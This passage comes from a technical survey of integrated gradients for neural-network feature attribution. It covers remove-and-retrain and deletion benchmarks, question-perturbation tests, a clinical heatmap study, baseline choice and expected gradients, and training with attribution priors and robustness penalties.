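A test on artificial data by Hooker and colleagues shows how far the original and retrained networks can differ. Only 4 of the 16 features carry information about the label, so a ranking that puts the other 12 first is meant to be the worst possible. When features were removed in that order, accuracy with retraining held until all 12 were gone. Without retraining it fell quickly, which Hooker and colleagues regarded as an error of the simpler test. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the 4. The original model, which an attribution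 is supposed to describe, may therefore depend on the 12 even though a retrained model can do without them.

Other researchers found the same poor result for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) presents it as evidence that a method can satisfy its axioms and still need benchmarking. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. In the same experiments, smoothing another method's maps improved its result, although smoothing adds no information about the network, which supports the suspicion about shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. *Full-Gradient Representation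 for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the label.

The result for integrated gradients is thus well replicated, but it concerns whether the data contain enough information for a new network to perform well without these pixels. It does not show that the attributions misstate how the original network used them.

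### Scores without retraining

Retraining is expensive. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each of the datasets they evaluated. Researchers who compare variants of integrated gradients therefore mostly use cheaper scores, which need only the original network:

- The deletion score. One removes the pixels in order, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and plots the network's output for the label against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a low score is good.
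- The insertion score. One starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A high score is good.
- Information curves. One again restores pixels to a blurred image, but plots the result against the amount of information in the picture, estimated from the size of the compressed file. The softmax information curve tracks the probability of the label, as a proportion of its value for the original image. The accuracy information curve tracks the share of images that the network classifies correctly. For both, a larger area is better.
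- Infidelity. One changes the input, uses the attributions to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared error of the prediction. A low value is good.

As an example of the deletion score, suppose the output falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0 as one removes the pixels a third at a time. The area under the straight lines joining these values is 1/3. A ranking that places the important pixels late might give 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, with an area of 2/3.

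The objection about unfamiliar images applies to the first three scores. Starting from a blurred image makes the change less abrupt than painting pixels black, but a photograph that is sharp in some places and blurred in others is still unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues found that deleting the pixels integrated gradients ranks highest lowers accuracy quickly when the model is not retrained, but the random control with retraining undermines this result as evidence that the ranking is good.

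Infidelity has a different limitation, which is that a low score doesn't show whether the network has learned anything. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues scrambled BERT, the infidelity of integrated gradients stayed low or even fell. This is not a defect, because the score measures whether the attributions match the network at hand.

### Changing questions to break the model

Researchers can also test attributions by using them to predict a network's mistakes. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to three systems that answer questions about photographs, tables and passages of text. The baseline was an empty question with the photograph, table or passage unchanged, so only the words of the question received attributions.

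The photograph system correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions, so Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical". The answer was still "very". In a larger test, they replaced the subjects of questions with unrelated nouns that consistently had low attributions, such as "childhood". The system gave the same answer to 75.6 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

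They then looked for words they expected to have too much influence. They wrote three harmless opening phrases from generic words with high attributions, and three more from words with low attributions as a control.

| Phrase added to the question | Attributions of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | high | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | high | 32.5% |
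| "what is the answer to" | high | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | low | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | low | 49.8% |

When a question counted as correct only if the system got it right with all three phrases, accuracy was 19 per cent for the phrases with influential words and 46.9 per cent for the control phrases. On the table system, four phrases with influential words lowered accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 per cent, and the control phrases lowered it to 27.1 per cent.

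The attributions also showed that the table system gave some right answers for the wrong reasons. Asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it picked the first row because of the word "gold". This worked only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. The system's accuracy fell to 23 per cent on a version of the test set with altered tables.

Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to fool the text system with an existing technique that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. They expected attempts to fail more often when the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question. Of these attempts, 63 per cent failed, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

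The photograph system kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all questions. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the system kept 44.3 per cent with no question at all, so most of the retained accuracy came from the photograph.

This study is stronger evidence for integrated gradients than the picture comparisons of 2017. The attributions led to predictions that could have failed, and the control phrases show that unusual wording alone did much less damage. The altered inputs are also less of a problem than deleted pixels, because a person would answer "in not many words, what colour is the car?" just as they would without the added phrase, and a system that cannot has a real fault. However, the study did not compare integrated gradients with other attribution methods, which might have found the same words. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose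 integrated gradients because it is easy to compute and is supported by axioms. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) applies the same strategy to a system meant to help blind people.

### Ophthalmologists with and without heatmaps

The retinal network of 2017 also led to a test with doctors. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal images from 1,612 diabetic patients on a five-level scale of diabetic retinopathy. The doctors graded images without help, with the network's predictions for each grade, and with those predictions plus a heatmap from integrated gradients. Sayres and colleagues compared the doctors' grades with a reference standard that specialists had agreed on.

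| Condition | Moderate or worse cases detected | Other cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predictions | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predictions and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The predictions account for nearly all of the improvement. The heatmap added 1.2 percentage points to the detection rate, well within the statistical uncertainty, and Sayres and colleagues concluded that it brought no further benefit in most cases. Predictions with heatmaps made the doctors more accurate on patients with retinopathy and less accurate on patients without it (p = 0.006). This may be because a heatmap always highlights something, even in a healthy eye, and a doctor may mistake the highlighted spot for a lesion. The loss of accuracy matters in screening because many of the patients are healthy.

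An earlier abstract by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), based on nine readers and 1,804 images, gives a more favourable impression. On eyes with the disease, the doctors chose the exact grade in 47.5 per cent of cases without help, 56.9 per cent with predictions, and 61.5 per cent with both predictions and heatmaps, each with a margin of error of more than 5 points. The heatmaps helped most when the image was poor, when the network's prediction for a diseased eye was uncertain, or when the eye had signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. Help also added 10 to 30 seconds per image, according to Nale's (2018) report on a conference presentation of the nine-reader study. In the published study, grading became faster with practice, most of all with heatmaps.

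Sayres and Krause (2018) presented the work in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* with two example cases, both showing the benefit of predictions alone. In one, two of three unaided doctors missed sight-threatening disease, and all three doctors who saw the predictions caught it. In the other, the network's highest score was for a healthy eye, but its smaller score for moderate disease was enough to alert the doctors.

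The study cannot show whether any benefit of the heatmaps came specifically from integrated gradients, because no group of doctors saw maps from another method or from a scrambled network. It also does not test whether the network uses the same signs as the doctors. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) still described that question as uninvestigated in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, and examined it with integrated gradients and a second heatmap method.

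## Choosing a baseline and averaging over many, from 2019

Because of the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, a feature that already has its baseline value gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose plumage gets no credit for the label "blackbird" when the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline gives that reading an attribution of 0.

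Integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value. This is right when the value means the feature is missing, but the same value can also be a real observation. In images, changing the baseline's colour changes which colour is ignored, so a white baseline ignores white pixels. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline, which helps because no pixel can match both.

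### What each baseline assumes about a missing pixel

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternative baselines on photographs. Each reflects a different assumption about what a pixel would look like if its value were unknown.

| Baseline | Assumption about a missing pixel | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant image | It has the possible value furthest from its actual one | The baseline reveals much of the image |
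| Blurred image | It resembles its surroundings | Smooth areas get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Every value is equally likely, whatever the other pixels show | It may match the actual value by chance |
| Gaussian noise | It is the actual value plus a random error | It may match the actual value by chance |
| Training image | It has the value found in some other real image | It may match the actual value by chance |

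Using the most distant image as the baseline addresses the blind spot directly. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0, so every pixel differs from the baseline by at least half the range. But this baseline is a crude negative of the photograph, so comparing the photograph with it no longer explains the output relative to a lack of information.

A blurred baseline matches how people imagine a loss of detail. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that looks like its neighbours, so the attributions favour edges and fine texture. The flank of a killer whale, which can get little attribution with a black baseline because it is black, could also get little with a blurred one because it is uniform.

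Both kinds of noise sample each pixel independently. The user must choose a width σ for the Gaussian version, which approaches uniform noise as σ grows. Real photographs look like neither, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Using training images as baselines preserves that similarity.

A single random baseline can still produce a speckled map, since some of its pixels happen to match the input. The matching pixels differ from draw to draw, so averaging the attributions over many draws is the natural remedy.

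### One expectation over baselines and positions

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, made this average into a method called expected gradients, with the training data as the source of baselines. If p(x') is the probability density of the baselines and IGᵢ(x, x') is feature i's attribution against one of them, the average is

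EGᵢ = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x') · p(x') dx'.

Each IGᵢ(x, x') contains a second integral, over the position t on the line from x' to x. Integrating a quantity over t from 0 to 1 gives its mean when t is a random number drawn uniformly from that range. Both integrals are therefore averages, and one can combine them into a single expectation:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ at x' + t(x − x'))],

where x' comes from the training data and t is uniform between 0 and 1. This leads to a simple sampling algorithm:

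1. Draw a training example x' and a number t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of F at the mixed input x' + t(x − x').
3. Multiply each partial derivative by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.
4. Repeat the first three steps k times and average the results for each feature.

Drawing x' and t together reduces the number of gradients needed. Computing integrated gradients in 50 steps for each of 100 baselines takes 5,000 gradients. With the combined expectation, 500 gradients can cover 500 different baselines at one random position each. The estimate has the right average for any number of samples k, and a small k only makes it noisier. Erion and colleagues could use k = 1 when they built the method into a training loop, because the noise averages out over many examples.

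*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that, when explaining a single input with the same number of gradients, attributions computed by random sampling approach their required total more slowly than those computed with one fixed baseline. The paper leaves users to decide whether avoiding the blind spot is worth the slower convergence.

The product F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally likely, shows what averaging does.

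| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The averaged attributions add up to 1, which is F(x) minus the mean output of the baselines. That mean generally differs from the output at the mean baseline. If the baselines are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal probability, both have output 0, and the averaged attributions (1/2, 1/2) again sum to 1. The mean of those two baselines is (1/2, 1/2), which has output 1/4. Integrated gradients from that single point gives (3/8, 3/8), which sums to 3/4. Averaging a thousand photographs into a single baseline image is therefore a different method from expected gradients.

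Expected gradients with Gaussian noise resembles SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input. If the baseline is x' = x + ε, where ε is the noise, each sample multiplies −εᵢ by the gradient at x + (1 − t)ε, a point between the baseline and the input. (*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* omits the minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every attribution.) The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input instead uses the factor xᵢ + εᵢ and takes the gradient at the noisy copy, x + ε.

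### Axioms for a distribution of baselines

The axioms of 2017 describe one input and one baseline, so they do not directly apply to an average over baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues worked out which of them need new wording. Four carry over as they stand: implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and affine scale invariance. In each case, if the property holds for every baseline separately, it also holds for the average. They restated four others:

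- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) minus the mean output of the baselines.
- Sensitivity: if the baselines differ from the input in one feature only, and their mean output differs from F(x), that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes F, the input has equal values for both, and swapping them leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged, they get equal attributions.
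- Non-decreasing positivity: if F never falls on the way to the input from any baseline that can occur, no attribution is negative.

Expected gradients satisfies all eight. Most of the proofs take one line, because they apply the original axiom to each baseline and then average. Symmetry is harder to prove, since an individual baseline such as (1, 0) can treat two interchangeable features differently. The condition on the distribution ensures that the mirror image (0, 1) is equally likely. The two baselines give attributions of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the difference cancels in the average.

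Erion and colleagues had claimed symmetry preservation without this condition, reasoning that a symmetric function of symmetric functions is symmetric. The example with baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) shows that the condition is necessary. The product treats x₁ and x₂ alike, and both equal 1 in the input, but their shares are 1/4 and 3/4 because x₁ already equals 1 in the second baseline and gets no share there. Corner and middle pixels in a collection of photographs rarely have interchangeable distributions, so the restated axiom will seldom apply to real images.

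The new wording also weakens sensitivity. Take F(x) = x at the input 0, with the baselines −1 and 1 equally likely. The output at 0 differs from the output at each baseline, and the attributions are 1 and −1. But the mean baseline output is 0, the same as F(0), so the axiom does not apply, and the only feature gets an average attribution of zero.

### What an average can hide

This cancellation is a practical problem. In the rent example, each square metre adds 10 to the rent. If we compare a flat of 80 square metres with one of 70 and one of 90, all with the same number of rooms, the area contributes 100 in the first comparison and −100 in the second. The average is zero, although the three flats differ only in area.

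In any linear model, the average attribution to feature i is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the feature's mean baseline value. Expected gradients therefore gives zero attribution to a feature with an average value, much as a black baseline gives zero to a black pixel. Gaussian noise centred on the input makes this worse, because the mean baseline is then the input itself and every feature of a linear model gets zero, apart from small effects where the noise would leave the permitted range of pixel values. In nonlinear networks the cancellation is usually incomplete, and what remains with Gaussian noise reflects how the function curves around the input.

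An average can hide disagreement even when the attributions don't have opposite signs. The baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give all the credit for the product to a different feature, but their average is the same even split that (0, 0) gives. Sarpong and Commey argue that differing attributions from different baselines are all valid because they are answers to different questions. This argument supports the individual attributions better than their average, which is not the answer to any one of those questions. A user who keeps the individual results can at least see how widely they vary.

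Averaging over baselines still requires choosing a distribution to draw them from. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises this objection to its own proposal, noting that averaging may only postpone the problem. It answers that supervised learning already assumes that the training and test data come from one distribution and that samples from it are available, so using this distribution to represent an unknown value requires no new assumption.

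This is a good argument for using training data over random noise, but training data isn't right for every purpose. A doctor who wants to know why a network classifies an eye as diseased may want to compare it only with healthy eyes. Adding more diseased eyes to the pool of baselines would change the attributions even if the network and the scan stayed the same. As with the temperature maps of Mamalakis and colleagues, the user has to decide which comparison they are interested in. Some researchers instead search for a baseline that the network assigns to another class.

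Even with a real image as the baseline, the path passes through unrealistic inputs. Halfway between two photographs, the network receives something like a double exposure. Sarpong and Commey point out that the line from an all-zero baseline can begin well outside the range of the data, where training has not constrained the gradients. Using a training image as the baseline solves that problem at the start of the line but not in the middle. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that mixtures of real images are not generally in the training distribution, and says the use of such inputs is still debated.

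### Does averaging give better attributions?

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 scores, using artificial data with correlated features. Each score measures the effect of keeping or removing the features that a method ranks highest, with missing values filled in by one of three methods. Expected gradients did better on 17 of the 18, with a reported p-value of 0.00007.

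The margins were mostly small, from about 0.1 to 7 per cent, while both methods did far better than the plain gradient on most scores. The significance test also treats the 18 scores as independent trials, although they are variations on one procedure applied to the same data. The procedure fills in missing values with averages, resampled values or estimates from the other features, which is closer to how expected gradients represents absence than to a single fixed baseline.

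*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the last problem more clearly. It removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline matched them when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. Such a test has to replace the missing pixels with something, and it may favour the baseline that represents missing pixels the same way. In another test, which removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. The article does not conclude which baseline is best.

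A better-controlled example in the same article uses handwritten digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the label, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images got more than 99 per cent right. An edge detector produced convincing maps that outlined the digits. Expected gradients, with training images as baselines, highlighted the corner, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would miss the patch in every 0, because that patch is also black.

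### Giving some baselines more weight

Expected gradients counts every sampled baseline equally. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* that some baselines are more informative than others for a given image, and that poor ones dilute the average. Their method, weighted integrated gradients, computes the attributions for each baseline, then finds how many of the highest-ranked pixels it must mask to halve the network's score. It weights each baseline in inverse proportion to that number. With two baselines, if one requires masking 100 pixels and the other 300, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. A binary search finds the number quickly, on the assumption that masking more pixels never raises the score.

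The weighted attributions sum to F(x) minus the weighted mean of the baseline outputs. They still satisfy Dummy, since a feature that gets zero attribution under every baseline also gets zero in any weighted average. They generally don't satisfy Linearity, because the weights depend on the model, so the attributions for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of the two models' attributions.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on seven image networks. Overlap is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, averaged over different numbers of pixels.

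| Average over seven networks | Equal weights | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.0575 | 0.0428 |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.407 | 0.455 |
| Time per image | 0.60 s | 3.45 s |

The improvement in the deletion score is weak evidence, because the method sets its weights by running a deletion test on the same image and network. A baseline gets more weight when its ranking makes the score fall quickly. The overlap is a more independent measure, but it is higher for attributions that land on the object, even if the network used the background.

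The comparison is also weak evidence about expected gradients as Erion and colleagues defined it, because none of the six baselines were training images. They were black, white, two plain colours computed from the image itself and two samples of random noise. Unequal weights may help most when the pool contains such artificial baselines.

Tran and colleagues also prove that their weights place more attribution, on average, on the relevant pixels than equal weights do. The proof assumes that baselines which do better in the masking test also tend to give more attribution to relevant pixels, so it assumes most of what one would want to establish. They checked this assumption using outlines of the objects in place of the unknown relevant pixels, and found the expected trend on all seven networks, with small exceptions on two.

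### Baselines drawn from the path itself

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws the baselines from the straight line between an initial baseline x' and the input. Averaging over them is the same as running integrated gradients once with unequal weights along the line.

To see why, let a sampled baseline lie at position s. Integrated gradients from there to the input covers only the stretch from s to 1, so feature i gets

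(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫ₛ¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at x' + t(x − x')) dt.

The gradient at position t contributes only if the sampled baseline lies before it. Let G(t) be the probability that this happens, known as the cumulative distribution function of s. Averaging over all the sampled baselines then gives

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(t) · (∂F/∂xᵢ at x' + t(x − x')) dt.

If every position is equally likely, G(t) = t, so each gradient is weighted in proportion to its distance from the initial baseline. The formula removes the need for random sampling. With m evenly spaced gradients, the error for a smooth model shrinks as 1/m, compared with 1/√m for random sampling.

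The attributions now sum to F(x) minus the mean output at the sampled positions, instead of F(x) − F(x'). For the product x₁x₂, with the initial baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), each feature gets ∫₀¹ t · t dt = 1/3. The total is 2/3, because the output at (1, 1) is 1 and the mean output along the line is 1/3.

Kamalov and colleagues present the weighting as a filter for noisy gradients. If every gradient along the line contains independent noise of the same strength, the weighting reduces the variance of the attributions to a third under uniform sampling. But it also shrinks the attributions. In a linear model it halves them, so their squares fall to a quarter and the variance relative to the squared attribution rises to 4/3 of its former value. Doubling the attributions to restore their size would leave them noisier than ordinary integrated gradients. The experiments added artificial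 noise to the gradients of three formulas with three variables each. They confirm the reduction to a third but don't test whether the explanations of a trained network improve.

The weighting also brings back some of the saturation problem integrated gradients was meant to solve. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, uniform path sampling lowers the attribution from 1 to 1/4 because the function's entire rise happens where the weights are low. Image classifiers can behave the same way. In the network examined in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the score for the correct label rose soon after the baseline and then levelled off.

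## Training models with constraints on their attributions

If attributions show that a network relies on something it should ignore, a developer still has to fix the network. One way to do so is to make the attributions part of training. Training normally adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ), which measures how wrong its predictions are. Erion and colleagues add a second term and minimise

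L(θ) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ)).

Here Φ(θ) stands for the attributions of the training examples, Ω is a function that maps them to one number, which is large when the attributions are of an unwanted kind, and λ sets the weight of that number. The second term is called an attribution prior because it expresses a belief, held before training, about what the attributions should look like.

One training step has four parts:

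1. Run a small batch of training examples through the network and compute the loss.
2. Compute the attributions for each example, using derivatives of the output with respect to the features.
3. Compute the penalty Ω from the attributions, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

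Training a model with constraints on its attributions requires second derivatives, because the attributions contain first derivatives. For F = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), with a baseline of zero and w₁x positive, the derivative with respect to x is w₁w₂, and integrated gradients attributes w₁w₂x to the feature. Calculating how a change in w₁ affects this attribution requires the derivative of w₁w₂ with respect to w₁, which is ∂²F/∂w₁∂x = w₂. Standard software can compute such derivatives, but the amount of computation grows with the number of gradients in each attribution.

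### Marking what the network should ignore

The first attribution prior, according to Erion and colleagues, came from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It penalises plain gradients instead of integrated ones. An expert marks the irrelevant features of an example, with Aᵢ = 1 for a marked feature and 0 for the others. The penalty for that example is

Ω = Σᵢ Aᵢ · (∂/∂xᵢ of Σₖ log pₖ)²,

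where pₖ is the predicted probability of label k. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. The same kind of network got 96 per cent on digits without squares, and penalising the gradients inside the squares restored accuracy to that level. In another test, they combined measurements of tumours with irrelevant measurements of iris flowers that happened to predict the label. Accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements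 from the test data. With the penalty, removing them barely changed the accuracy.

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but that doesn't work if those data contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the loss and the penalty are about equally large.

They also proposed a procedure for cases where nobody knows which features are misleading. It involves training a network, marking the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and training another network to work without them. On the digits, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on data without squares, although some later networks used the squares again. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses the right features.

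Penalising plain gradients may not stop a network from using a forbidden feature, because training can lower the penalty by making the network's response to that feature level off. Penalising integrated gradients avoids this problem, since the feature keeps its attribution even when the response to it has saturated.

### Identity terms in a toxicity classifier

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised integrated gradients in a network that detects toxic comments. They trained it on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and it gave the sentence "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915 and "I am straight" only 0.085. Their penalty is

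Ω = Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the attribution of a selected word and tᵢ its target. They selected words that name groups of people and set the targets to zero. After training with the penalty, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

They also tested the network on sentences made from templates, such as "I am ..." and "You are a moronic ...", with different identity terms filled in. The F1 score in the table balances missed toxic comments against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column adds up how far each identity term's false alarm rate is from the overall rate.

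| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, templates | Differences in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight for comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| All identity terms replaced by one symbol | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on attributions | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The penalty removed nearly all of the unequal treatment without making the network worse at its original task. Replacing the terms with one symbol necessarily removed it too, but lost information needed for the task. However, a template's label never depends on the identity term, so the templates cannot reveal errors caused by ignoring these words. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their network also ignores identity terms used as insults.

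They also tried the opposite, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. This helped considerably when they trained on only 1 or 5 per cent of the comments, and less with more data. With very little data, a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word did better than either network. A target of 1 is also hard to meet for several words in the same comment, because the output is a probability and so, by completeness, the attributions cannot add up to more than 1.

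The penalty increased training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes when each attribution used 50 gradients, and to 6 minutes when it used 10.

### One baseline per training step

Erion and colleagues reduced this computation with expected gradients. For images, they used one random baseline and one random position on the path for each training example, which adds only one gradient computation per step. A single sample gives a very rough estimate of the attribution, but the errors average out over thousands of steps, just as they do when each weight update is estimated from a small batch. The baselines can also come from the batch itself, which avoids loading more data.

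The averaging is not exact, because a penalty is usually not a linear function of the attributions. If Ω squares an attribution, the average penalty for one-sample estimates is the square of the true attribution plus the variance of the estimates. The variance term can be an advantage. In the rent example, the area's attributions of 100 and −100 cancelled out, but their squares average 10,000, so penalizing single samples also penalizes a dependence on area that doesn't show up in the averaged attribution.

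Another way to make the penalty cheap is to remove the biases from a ReLU network, since one gradient is then enough.

### Smooth images, related genes and few features

Earlier attribution priors needed a target attribution for each feature, or at least a list of irrelevant features. Erion and colleagues instead designed three penalties that compare attributions with each other.

The first applies to images and assumes that neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions. If φᵢⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, the penalty for one image is

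Ω = Σᵢⱼ ( |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢⱼ| ).

Training could lower this sum just by shrinking all the attributions, without changing any prediction, so Erion and colleagues first divided them by their standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made the network much more robust to random noise. At high noise levels it was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary network, which a penalty on plain gradients did not achieve. But accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent. When they limited this loss to 1 percentage point, both penalties improved robustness modestly. They also chose λ using accuracy on the test images, which makes the comparison less independent.

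The second penalty uses a network of genes, in which Wᵢⱼ measures how closely genes i and j are related:

Ω = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)².

Here φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i over all examples. The model used gene activity to predict how well 145 drugs kill the cancer cells of 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Erion and colleagues tested it on patients it had not seen and compared ten retrainings of each version. The network predicted drug response better with the penalty than without it (t = 3.59, p = 0.002). The penalised network also did better than a graph convolutional network, which has the gene relations built into its architecture (t = 3.30, p = 0.004). Penalising plain gradients gave no significant improvement.

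The best evidence comes from a control in which Erion and colleagues connected the same number of genes at random. That version did no better than an ordinary network (p = 0.23), so the gain came from the biological information rather than the penalty itself. However, the p-values reflect differences between retrainings, not between groups of patients. Erion and colleagues also report that the highest-ranked genes belonged to many more known biological pathways, but they say this is expected because the penalty spreads credit among related genes.

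The third penalty favours models that rely on few features. It uses the Gini coefficient G, best known as a measure of income inequality:

Ω = −2G = −Σᵢⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (n · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ).

With four features, G is 0 if all have the same average attribution and 3/4 if only one has a nonzero average attribution. Erion and colleagues used a health survey of 13,000 people with 35 variables, such as age and blood tests, to predict who would still be alive after ten years. They trained on only 100 people, used another 100 to choose λ, tested on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with new samples. The penalty gave a higher AUC than common penalties on the weights (p < 0.0001) and than the same Gini penalty applied to plain gradients. The p-value over 200 repetitions shows that the advantage is consistent but doesn't measure its size. The models were also sparser, but sparsity was measured by G, which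 training had maximised.

### Keeping attributions stable

An attacker can make changes to an image that are too small to see, leave the prediction as it was, and still alter the attributions almost completely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to resist this. Let x* be a slightly altered version of the image x, and ℓ the loss for one image. They apply integrated gradients to ℓ, with the original image as the baseline and the altered one as the input, and minimise the average over the training images of

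ℓ(x) + λ · max over x* of Σᵢ |IGᵢ|.

Each training step first searches for the altered image with the largest sum and then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

This objective has a close connection with adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a network on the altered images it handles worst. Suppose λ = 1 and we leave out the absolute values. By completeness, the attributions then add up to ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x), and the objective becomes

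ℓ(x) + max (ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x)) = max ℓ(x*),

which is exactly the objective of adversarial training. The absolute values make it stricter. Attributions of 5 and −5 add up to zero, so adversarial training would overlook them, but their absolute values add up to 10. For a network with one layer the two objectives coincide.

The best version by Chen and colleagues combines the two objectives. The last column of the table gives the share of the highest-ranked pixels (the top 100 for clothing and the top 1,000 for flowers) that were still among the highest-ranked after an attack on the attributions.

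| Data and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top pixels that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, ordinary | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% |
| Clothing, adversarial | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% |
| Clothing, combined | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% |
| Flowers, ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% |
| Flowers, adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% |
| Flowers, combined | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% |

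Adversarial training alone accounts for most of the improvement on flowers, but the penalty on attributions accounts for most of it on clothing. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) reports a further rise on clothing to 81.50 per cent, with almost the same accuracy.

Training worked less well than the formula suggests. On handwritten digits, the attribution term was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives make training unstable in deep networks. The penalty also doesn't directly measure how much an attribution map changes, because it covers only the short line between x and x*, while the maps for x and x* use two different straight lines from a common baseline.

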